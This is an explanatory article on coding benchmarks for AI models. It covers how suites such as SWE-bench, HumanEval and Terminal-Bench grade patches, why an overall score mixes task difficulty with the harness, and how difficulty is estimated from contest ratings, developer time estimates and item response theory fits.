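# Task difficulty in coding benchmarks and what the scores mean

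## What does a coding benchmark score measure?

A coding benchmark is a set of programming problems that researchers and companies use to measure how well an AI model writes software. The model attempts each problem, a program runs tests on the answer, and the score is the share of problems on which the tests pass. Companies publish these scores when they release a model, and readers use them to compare models.

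A *task* is one problem, with its instructions and the tests that grade the answer. A *suite* is the full set of tasks behind one score. *Pass rate* can mean the share of a suite's tasks that a model passes ("% Resolved" on the SWE-bench leaderboard), or the share of a model's repeated attempts at one task that pass. The number of attempts allowed at each task makes a large difference to a suite's score. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, tested Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code, on short Python exercises. Codex solved 28.8% of the exercises with one attempt at each, and 70.2% when it had 100 attempts at each and needed only one to pass.

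### One task, from issue to hidden tests

The SWE-bench suites take their tasks from GitHub, a site where programmers keep and discuss shared code. Someone reports a bug or asks for a feature in an *issue*. A developer proposes a change to the code in a *pull request*, and the project's maintainers merge it if they accept it. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *SWE-bench*, collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects. They kept merged ones that resolved an issue and also changed the project's tests. Then they ran those tests before and after each change, and kept only the candidates in which at least one test went from failing to passing. That left 2,294 tasks.

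One task comes from matplotlib, a library for drawing charts. A user wanted two charts with a shared vertical axis and wrote `sharey=1`. Python programmers often write 1 and 0 for True and False, but matplotlib stopped with an error because 1 was not on its list of valid values. The issue contains the two lines of code that cause the error, the error message, and a sentence on what the user expected. A model working on the task gets this text and the project's code from before the fix, but not the tests or the developers' fix.

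Claude 2, an Anthropic model from 2023, wrote a patch, which is a file listing the lines to remove and the lines to add. The old code handled `sharey` properly only when the value was True or False, and Claude 2 widened the condition to include 1 and 0. The matplotlib developers' patch instead accepts anything that is not a text string, and removes an old warning about whole numbers.

The difference between the two patches has no effect on the grade, which depends only on tests. The harness, the software that runs the model on the tasks and collects its answers, restores the code to its state before the fix and installs it. It then adds the developers' tests, applies the model's patch and runs everything. Two groups of tests count:

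- *Fail-to-pass* tests fail on the old code and pass once the developers' own fix is in place. The matplotlib task has one, and it checks shared axes.
- *Pass-to-pass* tests pass both before and after that fix. The matplotlib task has 39. They are there to catch a patch that cures the complaint and breaks something else.

A model solves the task only if every test in both groups passes. A test missing from the results counts as a failure, as does a patch the harness cannot apply. Claude 2's patch passed all 40 tests.

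Claude 2 did worse on an issue from astropy, an astronomy library. A user had reported that astropy could read commands in a certain type of file only if they were uppercase, although the format allows either case. The developers fixed this by making the search pattern ignore case. Claude 2 instead changed the pattern from uppercase to lowercase, so uppercase commands, which had worked before, no longer matched. Its patch failed the new test and some of the old ones.

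A patch that partly succeeds gets no credit. Jimenez and colleagues sorted 1,078 of Claude 2's patches by outcome and found that 110 had solved their task. Another 26 passed every fail-to-pass test but broke something that used to work. Those 26 scored zero, the same as the 471 patches that had no visible effect on the tests.

A pass also doesn't guarantee that a patch is good enough to merge. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, recruited four active maintainers from three of the projects to review patches that the automatic grader had marked correct. The maintainers would not have merged many of them.

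The harness affects the score. In the two examples above, Jimenez and colleagues gave Claude 2 the files that the developers' patch edited, and it solved 4.8% of SWE-bench. When a keyword search picked the files instead, it solved 1.96%. The gap between harnesses grew when later ones let models explore the code themselves. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reports that GPT-4 solved 2.7% of a 300-task subset with one early harness and 28.3% of the same subset with a better one. A score therefore measures a model and a harness together, even where a leaderboard names only the model.

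### The main suites, and how their tasks grew

*HumanEval*, the benchmark on which Chen and colleagues tested Codex, has 164 short, hand-written tasks. Each task gives the name of a Python function and a short description of what it should do, and the model writes the body. An average of 7.7 tests check each result.

*SWE-bench* has 2,294 tasks from GitHub. The codebases average 438,000 lines, and the developers' own fixes change an average of about 33 lines. A typical fix is smaller, changing around 15 lines in a single function.

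*SWE-bench Verified* is a 500-task subset of SWE-bench. To create it, OpenAI had 93 software developers screen 1,699 of the original tasks for vague instructions and unfair tests, and estimate how long each fix would take. Raykar's *What are popular AI coding benchmarks actually measuring?* puts the median solution at four lines. Verified was the standard benchmark for about a year and a half. OpenAI then announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) that it had stopped reporting the score, because of faulty tests and because models had seen some of the solutions in training. Verified is still good for studying difficulty, since the developers' time estimates are public.

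OpenAI recommended *SWE-bench Pro* in its place. Deng, Da and colleagues (2025) drew the suite's 1,865 tasks from 41 codebases, including private ones owned by start-ups, and released 731 of the tasks publicly. They left out trivial edits, and they expect that a task may take a professional hours or days. The average solution is 107 lines long and touches four files.

*Terminal-Bench* covers work at a computer's command line, such as compiling programs, training models and configuring systems. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) lists four parts to each task: an instruction, a container (an isolated software environment), a set of tests, and a reference solution. The tasks change between versions, so a Terminal-Bench score means little without a version number. Snorkel AI's *Agentic Coding* reports 80 tasks in version 1.0 (May 2025), 89 in version 2.0, 74 in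 version 3.0 and 66 in version 4.0 (August 2026).

In five years the typical task went from a function of a few lines to something closer to a project. According to a comparison by Terminal-Bench (2026), SWE-bench solutions are up to 500 lines long and Terminal-Bench solutions up to 10,000. The same team's newer Challenges, each a benchmark with a single task, require roughly 10,000 to 500,000 lines, which the team estimates would have taken a group of experts months. *SWE-Marathon* (2026) has only 20 tasks, but each attempt at a task uses an average of 27.2 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes.

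### The score as an average over difficulty

However long the tasks are, the arithmetic of the score is the same. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, write it like this:

S = (1/n) × [s(z₁) + s(z₂) + … + s(zₙ)]

Here n is the number of tasks and zᵢ is the difficulty of task i, on a scale from 0 to 1. The function s(z) is the model's chance of passing a task of difficulty z, which usually falls as z rises. The score S depends on both s(z), which is a property of the model, and the list of difficulties, which is a property of the suite. Nobody can recover either of them from S alone.

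A model's benchmark score may not be close to its chance of passing any one of the tasks. For example, Codex passed a HumanEval task that involves adding 1 to every number in a list with probability 0.9. Its probability was 0.17 for adding up the odd numbers in even positions and 0.005 for unscrambling a string of text. On a suite of just these three tasks, its expected score would be (0.9 + 0.17 + 0.005) / 3, or about 36%.

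Every task carries the same weight, 1/n. A group of tasks therefore counts in proportion to its size, and the commonest difficulty dominates the score. Suppose that a suite has 80 easy tasks and 20 hard ones, and that two models take it:

| | Easy tasks passed (of 80) | Hard tasks passed (of 20) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 76 (95%) | 4 (20%) | 80% |
| Model B | 72 (90%) | 8 (40%) | 80% |

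Models A and B have the same overall score, although Model B passes twice as many of the hard tasks. Model B leads by 20 percentage points on the 20 hard tasks, which is a difference of four tasks. Model A leads by only 5 points on the easy tasks, but that group is four times as large, so the difference is also four tasks. One point on the easy group therefore adds as much to the overall score as four points on the hard group. This weighting results from the number of easy and hard tasks in the suite, not from a decision about how much hard tasks should count. If the proportion of hard tasks changed and each model's pass rates on the two groups stayed the same, the models would no longer tie.

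Real suites can be more lopsided than this one. In SWE-bench Verified, the developers judged that 196 of the 500 fixes would take under 15 minutes and 45 would take over an hour, so those 45 tasks make up 9% of the score. The same applies to any other feature that tasks share. Brand and Denain (2025) point out in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* that nearly half of the tasks come from Django, a framework for building websites. A model's skill with that codebase therefore weighs almost as much as its skill with the other eleven combined.

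Running the same model on different tasks gives a sense of how much its score depends on the tasks. Anthropic's Fable 5, running in the company's Claude Code harness, passed 83.8% of Terminal-Bench 2.1 and 33.8% of Terminal-Bench 3.0. The model did not get worse between the two runs, but the Terminal-Bench team had set out to make version 3.0 harder. They also widened it to new kinds of work, so difficulty may not account for the whole 50-point drop.

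The formula simplifies by ranking all tasks from easy to hard in a single order, though models can differ in which tasks they find difficult. Jimenez and colleagues found that Claude 2 solved 110 tasks and SWE-Llama 13b, a model they had trained themselves, solved 91, but Claude 2 solved only 42% of the tasks that SWE-Llama solved. If both models had found the same tasks difficult, Claude 2 would have solved nearly all of them. It is therefore safer to read s(z) as an average over tasks of about the same difficulty, some of which suit a given model better than others.

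### Three meanings of "easy"

The example of models A and B left open what made 80 of the tasks easy. The arithmetic works whatever the answer, but the conclusion a reader may draw depends on what "easy" means, and people use the word in at least three ways.

A task can be easy for people, meaning that a competent developer would finish it quickly. The time estimates for SWE-bench Verified describe this kind of difficulty and don't directly measure how hard a task is for models.

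A task can be easy for current models, meaning that they nearly always pass it, without being easy for people, and the reverse is also true. The prompt for HumanEval's unscrambling task includes the code that did the scrambling, and a correct answer is almost a copy of that code with one expression reversed. Most programmers would probably find that simple enough, but Codex solved it about once in 200 attempts. Which tasks are easy for models also changes over time. The Terminal-Bench team calls a task "saturated" when every model in the latest generation of every family they test solves it five times out of five. They dropped two such tasks from version 4.0, although the tasks had not changed since the team added them about a month earlier.

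A task can also be easy relative to the rest of its suite. Terminal-Bench 2.0 labels its tasks easy, medium or hard. *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026) splits the 89 tasks into 36 for development and 53 for the final test, balancing the labels so that neither set would be unusually easy or hard. Relative labels are enough for that purpose, but they don't carry over to another suite. Every solution in SWE-bench Pro changes at least 10 lines, so even the smallest is longer than the median solution in Verified, and a task near the easy end of Pro could rank well above the easy end of Verified. The z in the formula, as Sun and colleagues calculate it, has the same limitation. They rescale the difficulties within each benchmark to run from 0 to 1, so tasks with a difficulty of 0.2 in two different suites may be very different.

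## How do benchmark designers judge how hard a task is for people?

The most direct way to find out how hard a task is for people is to time several of them doing it. This is expensive for a suite of several hundred tasks, so designers more often borrow difficulty labels from programming contests, ask developers to estimate how long each task would take, or look at the size of the original solution.

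### Labels from programming contests

Contest problems come with evidence of difficulty, because many people have already tried them under the same rules. APPS, an early benchmark of contest-style problems, has three difficulty levels: introductory, interview and competition. *TaskEval* (Tambon, Nikanjam and colleagues, 2024) describes the APPS difficulty labels as subjective scores from contestants.

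In *LiveCodeBench*, Jain, Han and colleagues (2024) sorted 511 problems from three contest sites into 182 easy, 206 medium and 123 hard. They kept LeetCode's own easy, medium and hard labels. AtCoder and Codeforces give each problem a number instead, so Jain and colleagues chose cut-offs for each site. An AtCoder problem is easy below 200 and hard from 400. A Codeforces problem is easy at 800, the lowest rating they used, and hard above 1000.

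LiveCodeBench left out AtCoder problems rated above 500 and took Codeforces problems only from contests for weaker entrants, because the best models in early 2024 solved almost none of the harder ones. Its "hard" label therefore means hard among the problems that those models had some chance of solving.

*OJBench* (2025) judges difficulty from contestants' votes and behaviour instead of ratings. For problems from NOI, an informatics olympiad, the contestants who solved a problem vote on its difficulty. Those who failed don't vote, which probably makes the hardest problems look easier than they were. For team contests, the difficulty score depends on the share of teams that attempted the problem, since teams tend to skip what looks hard. This share reflects how hard a problem looks at first reading, which can differ from how hard it is to solve.

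### What a Codeforces rating is relative to

Codeforces gives its contestants ratings that rise and fall with their results, and it puts problems on the same scale. According to Codeforces, a contestant whose rating equals a problem's rating has about a 50% chance of solving it in a typical round. The chance is 75% if the contestant's rating is 200 points higher than the problem's, and 90% if it is 400 points higher. These figures fit the Elo formula, which comes from chess:

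P = 1 / (1 + 10^((d − r)/400))

Here r is the contestant's rating, d is the problem's rating and P is the chance that the contestant solves the problem. After a round, the site has every entrant's r and a record of who solved the problem. The rating d is roughly the value at which the number of solvers predicted by the formula matches the actual number.

Suppose that all the entrants in a round are rated 1500 and 24% of them solve a certain problem. The formula gives 24% when d is about 1700, so the problem is rated 1700. If the entrants had all been rated 2000, the formula predicts that 85% would have solved it, which would also give a rating of 1700. In theory, then, a problem's rating doesn't depend on who enters the round.

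Difficulty ratings can be distorted because entrants choose which problems to try. In *Setting problem difficulties* (2020), a user called tem_shett complained about the last problem of a Division 3 round, a contest for lower-rated entrants. The problem was rated 2600, which would mean that a contestant rated 2600, far above the level of the round, had only an even chance of solving it. The site's founder, who posts as MikeMirzayanov, confirmed that hard Division 3 problems often had inflated ratings. Strong contestants had entered those rounds unofficially and skipped the hard problems, and the calculation treated them as unable to solve the problems they skipped. He changed the formulas but warned that the new ratings were not perfect either.

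A commenter under the original Codeforces announcement gave another example, a team contest problem rated 2500 that the commenter thought deserved about 1500. The commenter believed few teams had solved it because nobody wanted to read its long description during the contest.

A Codeforces rating is therefore relative to the people who enter Codeforces rounds, who work against the clock and divide their time among several problems. It also depends on what those contestants already know or have prepared. *LiveCodeBench Pro* (2025), a suite of 584 contest problems, has a category of "knowledge-heavy" problems, which are much easier for a contestant who has ready-made code or already knows the right theorem. The rating can't be converted into the hours a professional developer would need.

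### The SWE-bench annotation campaign

GitHub issues have no contest results, so OpenAI asked 93 developers with Python experience to estimate how hard SWE-bench tasks were. OpenAI's engineers first labelled 50 tasks carefully, and applicants had to pass tests based on those 50 before they could join. Three developers separately labelled each of 1,699 tasks sampled at random from SWE-bench. The developers were not necessarily experts in the codebases, but OpenAI gave them time to get to know each one.

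The questionnaire in OpenAI's *SWE-bench Annotation Instructions* was mainly meant to find faulty tasks, and it covered difficulty only near the end. Annotators followed a fixed order, starting by opening the pull request that had resolved the issue. They then read the issue and rated, from 0 to 3, how well it specified what to do. Next they studied the developers' fix and the new tests, and rated how reliably the tests would accept other correct solutions.

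Then they estimated how long it would take to understand the problem, "arrive at a solution and write the code for a solution". They were to imagine an experienced engineer who had already spent "a few hours" getting to know the project's code. If the issue was too vague to solve, they could assume that someone had clarified what was wanted, but not how to do it. The question had four possible answers, each with an example:

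| Answer | Example in the instructions | Share of the 1,699 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Under 15 minutes | A trivial change, such as adding some assertions (automatic checks) to a function | 24.5% |
| 15 minutes to 1 hour | A small change that needs a bit of thought | 53.3% |
| 1 to 4 hours | Rewriting much of a function, or editing several files | 19.4% |
| Over 4 hours | An obscure issue that needs a lot of research, with more than 100 lines to change | 2.8% |

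The shares come from *SWE-bench Multimodal* (2024), a related suite whose tasks include images. They cover the whole sample, not just the 500 tasks that became SWE-bench Verified. Annotators also explained each estimate in writing and rated their confidence in their answers from 1 to 5.

Three annotators estimated how long each task would take, but each task has only one published label. For the two quality questions, OpenAI used the most severe rating, so a single annotator could get a task removed. OpenAI did not say in its announcement how it combined the time estimates. The method could change a task's label. If the three annotators answered "under 15 minutes", "15 minutes to 1 hour" and "1 to 4 hours", the median would put the task in the second band and the maximum in the third.

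OpenAI then used the time labels to choose the tasks for Verified. It kept as many as possible from the two longest bands and filled the remaining places at random. Long tasks still became rarer. Based on the shares in the table, about 377 of the 1,699 tasks were in the two longest bands, and only 45 of those (12%) were included in Verified. Across all the bands, 32% of tasks passed the quality screen. The issues that would take longest were apparently also the most likely to be vague or have unfair tests.

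### Do annotators agree with each other?

Oliva, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2025), in *SPICE*, measured agreement in OpenAI's annotations with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for agreement no better than chance. They found an alpha of 0.41 for the ratings of the tests and 0.24 for the ratings of how clear the issues were (0.21 elsewhere in the paper). They regard anything below about 0.67 as too unreliable to use. They left out the time estimates because those weren't used to remove faulty tasks, and OpenAI's announcement doesn't include an agreement figure for them either. OpenAI published the annotations, so other researchers could calculate one.

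Annotators have to understand unfamiliar code to judge either a task's quality or the time it would take, though low agreement on quality doesn't prove low agreement on time. Oliva and colleagues repeated OpenAI's exercise with seven software engineering researchers, who used its two quality questions to label 840 tasks from SWE-Gym, another collection of GitHub issues. They spent about 882 hours over seven weeks, and agreement never reached 0.67. Agreement about the tests was relatively high in the first week, when many tasks came from a project the team had already discussed in depth. It was lowest in a week with a project that the annotators didn't know well enough to judge.

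*SWE-bench Multimodal* used OpenAI's time bands but labelled only 100 of its tasks, partly because its designers expected annotators' answers to vary.

People can agree on how long shorter tasks would take. Tambon and colleagues asked crowd workers how long they would need for each of 120 tasks, most of which involved writing a single function or part of a class. Five people estimated each task, and all but six tasks reached the agreement threshold in the first round. For those six, a new group saw the earlier estimates and comments before answering, and only one task still fell short. The workers could judge these tasks from a written description, without searching through a large codebase. None of them wrote the code, so the study doesn't show whether their estimates were accurate. The estimates were also a poor match for how difficult the tasks were for models. Their agreement with a measure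 based on five models' results was 0.21 in one suite and 0.14 in the other, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

### Do the estimates match the time the work takes?

Researchers at METR tested some of the SWE-bench Verified labels by timing paid engineers on six tasks (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*). Four of the tasks were labelled "under 15 minutes", but the engineers took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes, so two of these tasks took long enough to belong in the band for 1 to 4 hours. The other two tasks were labelled "1 to 4 hours" and took between 2 and 3 hours.

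Six tasks are about 1% of the suite, and Brand and Denain rightly caution against drawing strong conclusions from them. The result gives some support to the order of the bands, since both long tasks took longer than any of the short ones. It gives much less support to reading the shortest band as a number of minutes. The geometric mean of the four short tasks was 33 minutes, whereas Kwa and colleagues converted that band's label to 3.9 minutes, the geometric mean of 1 and 15.

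Part of the overrun may have little to do with difficulty, because an annotator who considers only the fix would leave out the time people spend reading instructions or working out how to submit. Kwa and colleagues watched recordings of 50 attempts at METR's own tasks and found that these activities took between a quarter and three quarters of people's time on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes.

Familiarity with the code can make a larger difference. Kwa and colleagues also timed maintainers and outside contractors on issues from one of METR's own codebases. Fixing one issue, an error about a missing file, only required creating a folder, which took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81. On the four issues with times for both groups, the contractors took between 5 and 18 times as long. The missing-file issue would be rated as under 15 minutes for the maintainer and 1 to 4 hours for the contractor.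 The engineer in OpenAI's question, who has spent a few hours with the codebase, falls somewhere between the two, and annotators who were often new to the code had to guess where.

The order of the questions probably lowered the estimates as well. Annotators had already read the developers' fix when they reached the difficulty question. A four-line patch looks like a few minutes' work to someone who has just seen it, but an engineer starting from the issue has to find which four lines to change.

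The estimates also assume that the engineer succeeds. OpenAI acknowledges this and expects that a typical engineer would solve fewer than 100% of the tasks. Two tasks can share the label "15 minutes to 1 hour" even if nearly every engineer would finish one and half would give up on the other. A Codeforces rating, by contrast, reflects how many people solve a problem in a round, but not how long they spend on it.

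### The size of the change as a stand-in

Every SWE-bench task comes with the developers' fix, so anyone can count the lines it changes without hiring annotators. The count agrees fairly well with the time labels. In Verified, Brand and Denain found that fixes changed an average of 5 lines for tasks labeled under 15 minutes, 14 for 15 minutes to 1 hour, and 50 for 1 to 4 hours. In *Multi-SWE-bench* (2025), which extends the idea of SWE-bench to other programming languages, tasks with longer time estimates also tend to have fixes that touch more lines and files, as well as longer issue descriptions.

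OpenAI's annotators could see the fix when they estimated how long a task would take, and their instructions mentioned "more than 100 lines" as a sign of the longest time band. Some of the match between estimated time and the fix's size must therefore come from annotators using size as a clue, so the match is weaker support for the labels than it looks.

The size of a change can also be a poor guide to the difficulty of an individual task. One issue in METR's codebase required adding simple comments to 10 Python files, more files than most SWE-bench fixes touch, yet a maintainer finished it in about 5 minutes. Conversely, a change of one or two lines can follow hours of searching for the cause of a bug. A minimum size, such as the 10 lines that SWE-bench Pro requires, removes the smallest edits but doesn't guarantee that the remaining tasks are hard.

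*DARE* (Lee, Jung and Nam, 2026) combines size with many other features of each task, 151 in total, including how clearly the issue points to the code that needs changing, how complex the tests are, and how the affected files connect to the rest of the project. But it uses them to predict how often AI agents fail, so the results don't show how well the same features would predict difficulty for people.

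### Why "hard" does not carry over to another suite

Designers choose cut-offs that suit their own suite, and they reuse the same few words. *ProBench* (2025), another suite of contest problems, has its own division of the Codeforces scale, and *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), which tests how well models operate ordinary computer programs, has its own time bands. The word "hard" then covers all of these:

| Suite | What counts as "hard" |
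|---|---|
| *LiveCodeBench*, Codeforces problems | Rating above 1000, up to 1300 |
| *ProBench*, Codeforces problems | Rating above 2400 |
| *LiveCodeBench Pro* | Rating above 3000 |
| *OJBench*, NOI problems | 6 or 7 on a scale from 0 to 7, by solvers' votes |
| *Multi-SWE-bench* | An estimated hour or more |
| *OSWorld 2.0* | More than 2 hours for a skilled user |

The first three rows use the same scale, so they are easy to compare. A Codeforces problem rated 1300 is hard in LiveCodeBench and easy in ProBench. By the Elo formula, a contestant with an even chance of solving that problem would have about 1 chance in 560 of solving a problem rated 2400, where ProBench's hard problems begin, and about 1 in 18,000 of solving one rated 3000. The formula may not be accurate so far from an even chance, but the gap is clearly very large. A model that solves half of the hard problems in LiveCodeBench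 might solve none of those in LiveCodeBench Pro.

The other rows don't share a scale with the first three. No formula converts a contest rating into working time, because the ratings describe contestants solving short algorithmic puzzles, while the time estimates describe developers working in large codebases. Benchmarks also label the same working time differently, so a 90-minute task is hard in Multi-SWE-bench and medium in OSWorld 2.0. Using a number instead of a label doesn't always help. Lee and colleagues define difficulty as the share of AI agents that fail a task, but a task with the same failure rate can be among the easier ones in one suite and among the harder ones in another.

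Difficulty comparisons between two suites are safer when both use the same question and the same time bands. *SWE-bench Multimodal* reused those from SWE-bench and put 44% of its sampled tasks above one hour, against 22% of the SWE-bench sample. This suggests that its tasks are harder for people, although the 44% comes from only 100 tasks.

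## How is difficulty worked out from the results of models?

Task difficulty can also be estimated from models' results, without annotators. *DARE* uses the simplest measure, a task's failure rate across several models.

A task's failure rate depends on which models attempt it. Suppose two out of four models fail a task, giving a failure rate of 50%. If the four were small models from 2023, almost any current model might pass the task, but if they were the four strongest models of 2026, the task is hard for every model.

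Sun and colleagues measured difficulty in HumanEval by running 12 models, ranging from 1.7 billion to 397 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). For a 50-task version of SWE-bench Verified, they used published results from leading commercial models. Because the two sets of models differ, a 50% failure rate in HumanEval doesn't mean the same as a 50% failure rate in SWE-bench.

### The one-parameter model

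Item response theory, a method from educational testing, deals with this by estimating the ability of the test-takers and the difficulty of the questions together. In its simplest version, the chance that a model passes a task is

P(pass) = σ(θ − b), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here θ is the model's ability and b is the task's difficulty. The logistic function σ turns θ − b into the probability that the model passes the task. A model whose ability equals the task's difficulty has a 50% chance of passing. The chance is 73% if its ability is one unit higher and 27% if it is one unit lower. This is the same curve as the Elo formula behind Codeforces ratings, with one unit of ability equal to about 174 rating points.

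Nobody knows θ or b in advance. The data is a table with a row for each model, a column for each task, and a 1 or 0 in each cell for a pass or failure. A program then looks for the abilities and difficulties that make this table most probable, which means maximising the sum, over all cells, of

y × log P + (1 − y) × log(1 − P)

where y is the 1 or 0 in the cell and P is the formula's chance of a pass. A cell costs little if the formula gave the actual result a high probability, and a lot if it gave that result a low one.

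At the best fit, the predicted number of passes on each task equals the actual number. Suppose four models have abilities of 0, 1, 2 and 3, and two of them pass a task. The task's difficulty must be 1.5, because the four predicted probabilities then add up to 2. If the models had abilities of 2, 3, 4 and 5, two passes would give a difficulty of 3.5. Both tasks have a failure rate of 50%, but the second is two units harder. The abilities come from the models' results on all the other tasks, so the program can start with a guess at the abilities, work out the difficulties, use those to correct the abilities, and repeat until the numbers barely change.

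The correction matters only when different models attempted different tasks. If every model attempts every task equally often, the one-parameter model ranks the tasks in the same order as the failure rate, because the fit depends on how many models passed a task, not which ones.

The formula uses only the difference between ability θ and difficulty b, so adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty doesn't change its result. Difficulties from two separate fits can therefore be compared only if the fits share some models or tasks.

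If no model passed a task, a higher difficulty b always fits the results better, so the best-fitting value is infinite. Sun and colleagues avoid this by assuming in advance that abilities and difficulties follow a bell curve around zero. This keeps every estimate finite, but the estimate for an unsolved task depends heavily on the assumption.

Sun and colleagues also checked how much the difficulties depend on any one model by removing each of the 12 in turn and fitting again. For HumanEval, the new difficulties had an average correlation of 0.99 with the originals, and the lowest correlation in any of the 21 suites they checked was 0.91. The estimates therefore don't depend heavily on any single model. The check doesn't show how the difficulties would change if 12 much stronger models replaced the whole group, and it didn't cover SWE-bench.

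### Which tasks register an improvement

The formula also shows which tasks are useful for measuring a given model. Suppose that a suite has three tasks, with difficulties of −2, 1 and 3, and that a model's ability rises from 1 to 2:

| Task difficulty | Pass rate at ability 1 | Pass rate at ability 2 | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 95.3% | 98.2% | 2.9 |
| 1 | 50.0% | 73.1% | 23.1 |
| 3 | 11.9% | 26.9% | 15.0 |

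The model improved by the same amount in every row, but its pass rate on the easiest task hardly moved because it was already close to 100%. Its pass rate rose less on the hardest task than on the middle one because it still usually fails the hardest task. If the model improved further, from 3 to 4, its pass rates would rise by 0.4, 7.2 and 23.1 points, and the hardest task would then be the most useful for measuring the improvement.

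Statisticians measure this usefulness with *Fisher information*, which in the one-parameter model is P × (1 − P). It is highest, at 0.25, when the model has a 50% chance of passing. For a model with an ability of 1, the task at −2 provides only 0.045. Five or six tasks like that would be needed to estimate the model's ability as precisely as one task at difficulty 1.

### A second parameter for discrimination

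The one-parameter model assumes that an extra unit of ability helps equally on all tasks of the same difficulty. The two-parameter model drops this assumption and gives each task a *discrimination*, a:

P(pass) = σ(a × (θ − b))

When a is high, the pass rate climbs steeply around the task's difficulty, so the task separates slightly weaker models from slightly stronger ones. For a task at difficulty 1, a rise in ability from 1 to 2 adds 38.1 percentage points to the pass rate if a is 2, but only 12.2 if a is 0.5.

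Low discrimination can be a sign of a faulty task, where luck or a misprint affects the result more than ability does. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues, 2025) found that many questions with low discrimination had wrong reference answers. Negative discrimination is even more suspicious, because it means weaker models pass more often than stronger ones.

Tambon and colleagues used a two-parameter model in *TaskEval*, and found 12 tasks with low difficulty and negative discrimination. They checked these by hand and found problems with the instructions in eight. One of the eight asks for a function that calculates the cosine of an angle in degrees, using a helper function whose code the models can't see. Most models converted the angle to radians before calling the helper, which is normally correct. But the helper also converts it, so their answers were wrong.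 The two weakest models skipped this step more often and did better.

A task can have a negative value without being faulty. One such task is to write a function that keeps only the whole numbers in a list. GPT-3.5 often failed it by using a check that counts True and False as whole numbers in Python, while the weaker Code Llama tended to use a stricter check. Tambon and colleagues tested only five models, so some of the negative values could also be due to chance.

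The second parameter isn't always worth adding. Sun and colleagues compared the two versions on 25 benchmarks, using a standard criterion that rewards a good fit and penalises extra parameters. The one-parameter model did better on 21 of them. The other four were maths benchmarks, where technical problems made the two-parameter fits unreliable. Hofmann and colleagues used two parameters, but they had results from 102 models. A dozen models may be too few to estimate a separate slope for every task.

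### The task and its wording

A fitted difficulty reflects the wording of the prompt as well as the task itself. Tambon and colleagues wanted to measure the difficulty of the underlying task, so they had GPT-4 write 18 prompts for each one, with six wordings at each of three levels of detail. The least detailed prompts say what the function should do, and the most detailed describe the solution almost line by line. Each model wrote five answers to each prompt, or 90 per task. The share of correct answers then replaced the single pass or failure in the table.

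The new prompts could give very different results from the original prompt. All five models passed a database query task with the original prompt, which includes an example of the finished query. The new prompts left out examples, and the task's difficulty came out at 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1. Another task asks for a function that checks that a list is in ascending order and that no number has "more than 1 duplicate". All five models failed with this wording. Many more answers were correct when the prompt said that no number may appear more than twice, and the task's difficulty was only 0.17.

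A task tested with a single prompt can look hard because of one confusing phrase, or easy because of one helpful example. An average over 18 prompts better shows whether models can do that kind of work. It doesn't necessarily predict the benchmark's score any better, since that score is based only on the original prompt. The five models in the study are also old and mostly small, and newer models may be less sensitive to wording.

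### Separating the model from the harness

Coding leaderboards seldom provide a good table for fitting the formula. Each entry is an *agent*, a particular model in a particular harness, and the same combination rarely appears on two leaderboards. Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, got around this by splitting ability into two parts:

P(pass) = σ(θ_model + θ_harness − b)

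If the same model appears on two leaderboards in different harnesses, its results now link the leaderboards. Ge and colleagues applied this to SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro, Terminal-Bench 2.0 and GSO, a suite in which agents must speed up existing programs nearly as much as an expert did.

The formula assumes that a good harness adds the same amount of ability to every model. Ge and colleagues tested this by withholding some agents' results and predicting them from the results of other agents that used the same model or the same harness. They measured accuracy with the AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen pass had a higher predicted probability of passing than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. On SWE-bench Verified, the predictions had an AUC of 0.930, compared with 0.852 for a baseline that used only each task's average pass rate.

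The abilities of individual harnesses are less certain. Of the 72 harnesses, 46 appear only once in the data, so the fit can't separate the harness's ability from that of the model using it. Ge and colleagues also warn that simply adding the two abilities may stop working as companies train models together with their own harnesses.

The four suites share one scale, so their difficulties can be compared directly, which isn't possible with the labels "easy" and "hard". The average difficulty was −0.87 for SWE-bench Verified, 0.41 for SWE-bench Pro and 2.91 for GSO. An agent with a 50% chance of solving a Pro task of average difficulty would have about a 78% chance on an average Verified task and an 8% chance on an average GSO task. Ge and colleagues left out the tasks that no agent had solved, so these averages understate the difficulty of suites with many unsolved tasks.

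### Predicting the difficulty of a new task

A benchmark designer may want to know how hard a task is before paying for any runs. One run through SWE-bench Verified costs $350 to $500 on average, according to Ge and colleagues. They therefore tried to predict b from the issue, the repository (the project's code), the developers' solution and the tests, all of which a designer already has.

Claude Opus 4.6 read the issue, solution and tests, and rated each task on 12 scales. These included how much the issue hints at the solution, how much specialist knowledge the task needs, and how hard the cause of the bug is to find. GPT-5.4 explored the repository and added three ratings, including the size of the codebase. Another model converted the issue and solution into an *embedding*, a long list of numbers that represents a text. Ge and colleagues then fitted a weighted sum of all these numbers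 to the known difficulties, and used the same weights to predict the difficulties of tasks they had held back.

They compared the predictions with two reference points. The baseline gives each agent its average pass rate on the other tasks, as if all new tasks were equally hard. The upper limit is an ordinary fit that includes the agents' actual results on the held-back tasks. The figures are AUCs:

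| Suite | Baseline | Predicted difficulty | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 0.718 | 0.841 | 0.945 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 0.656 | 0.763 | 0.918 |
| GSO | 0.718 | 0.787 | 0.916 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 0.732 | 0.792 | 0.932 |

On SWE-bench Verified, the predictions closed a little over half of the gap between the baseline and the upper limit. On Terminal-Bench, they closed about 30%.

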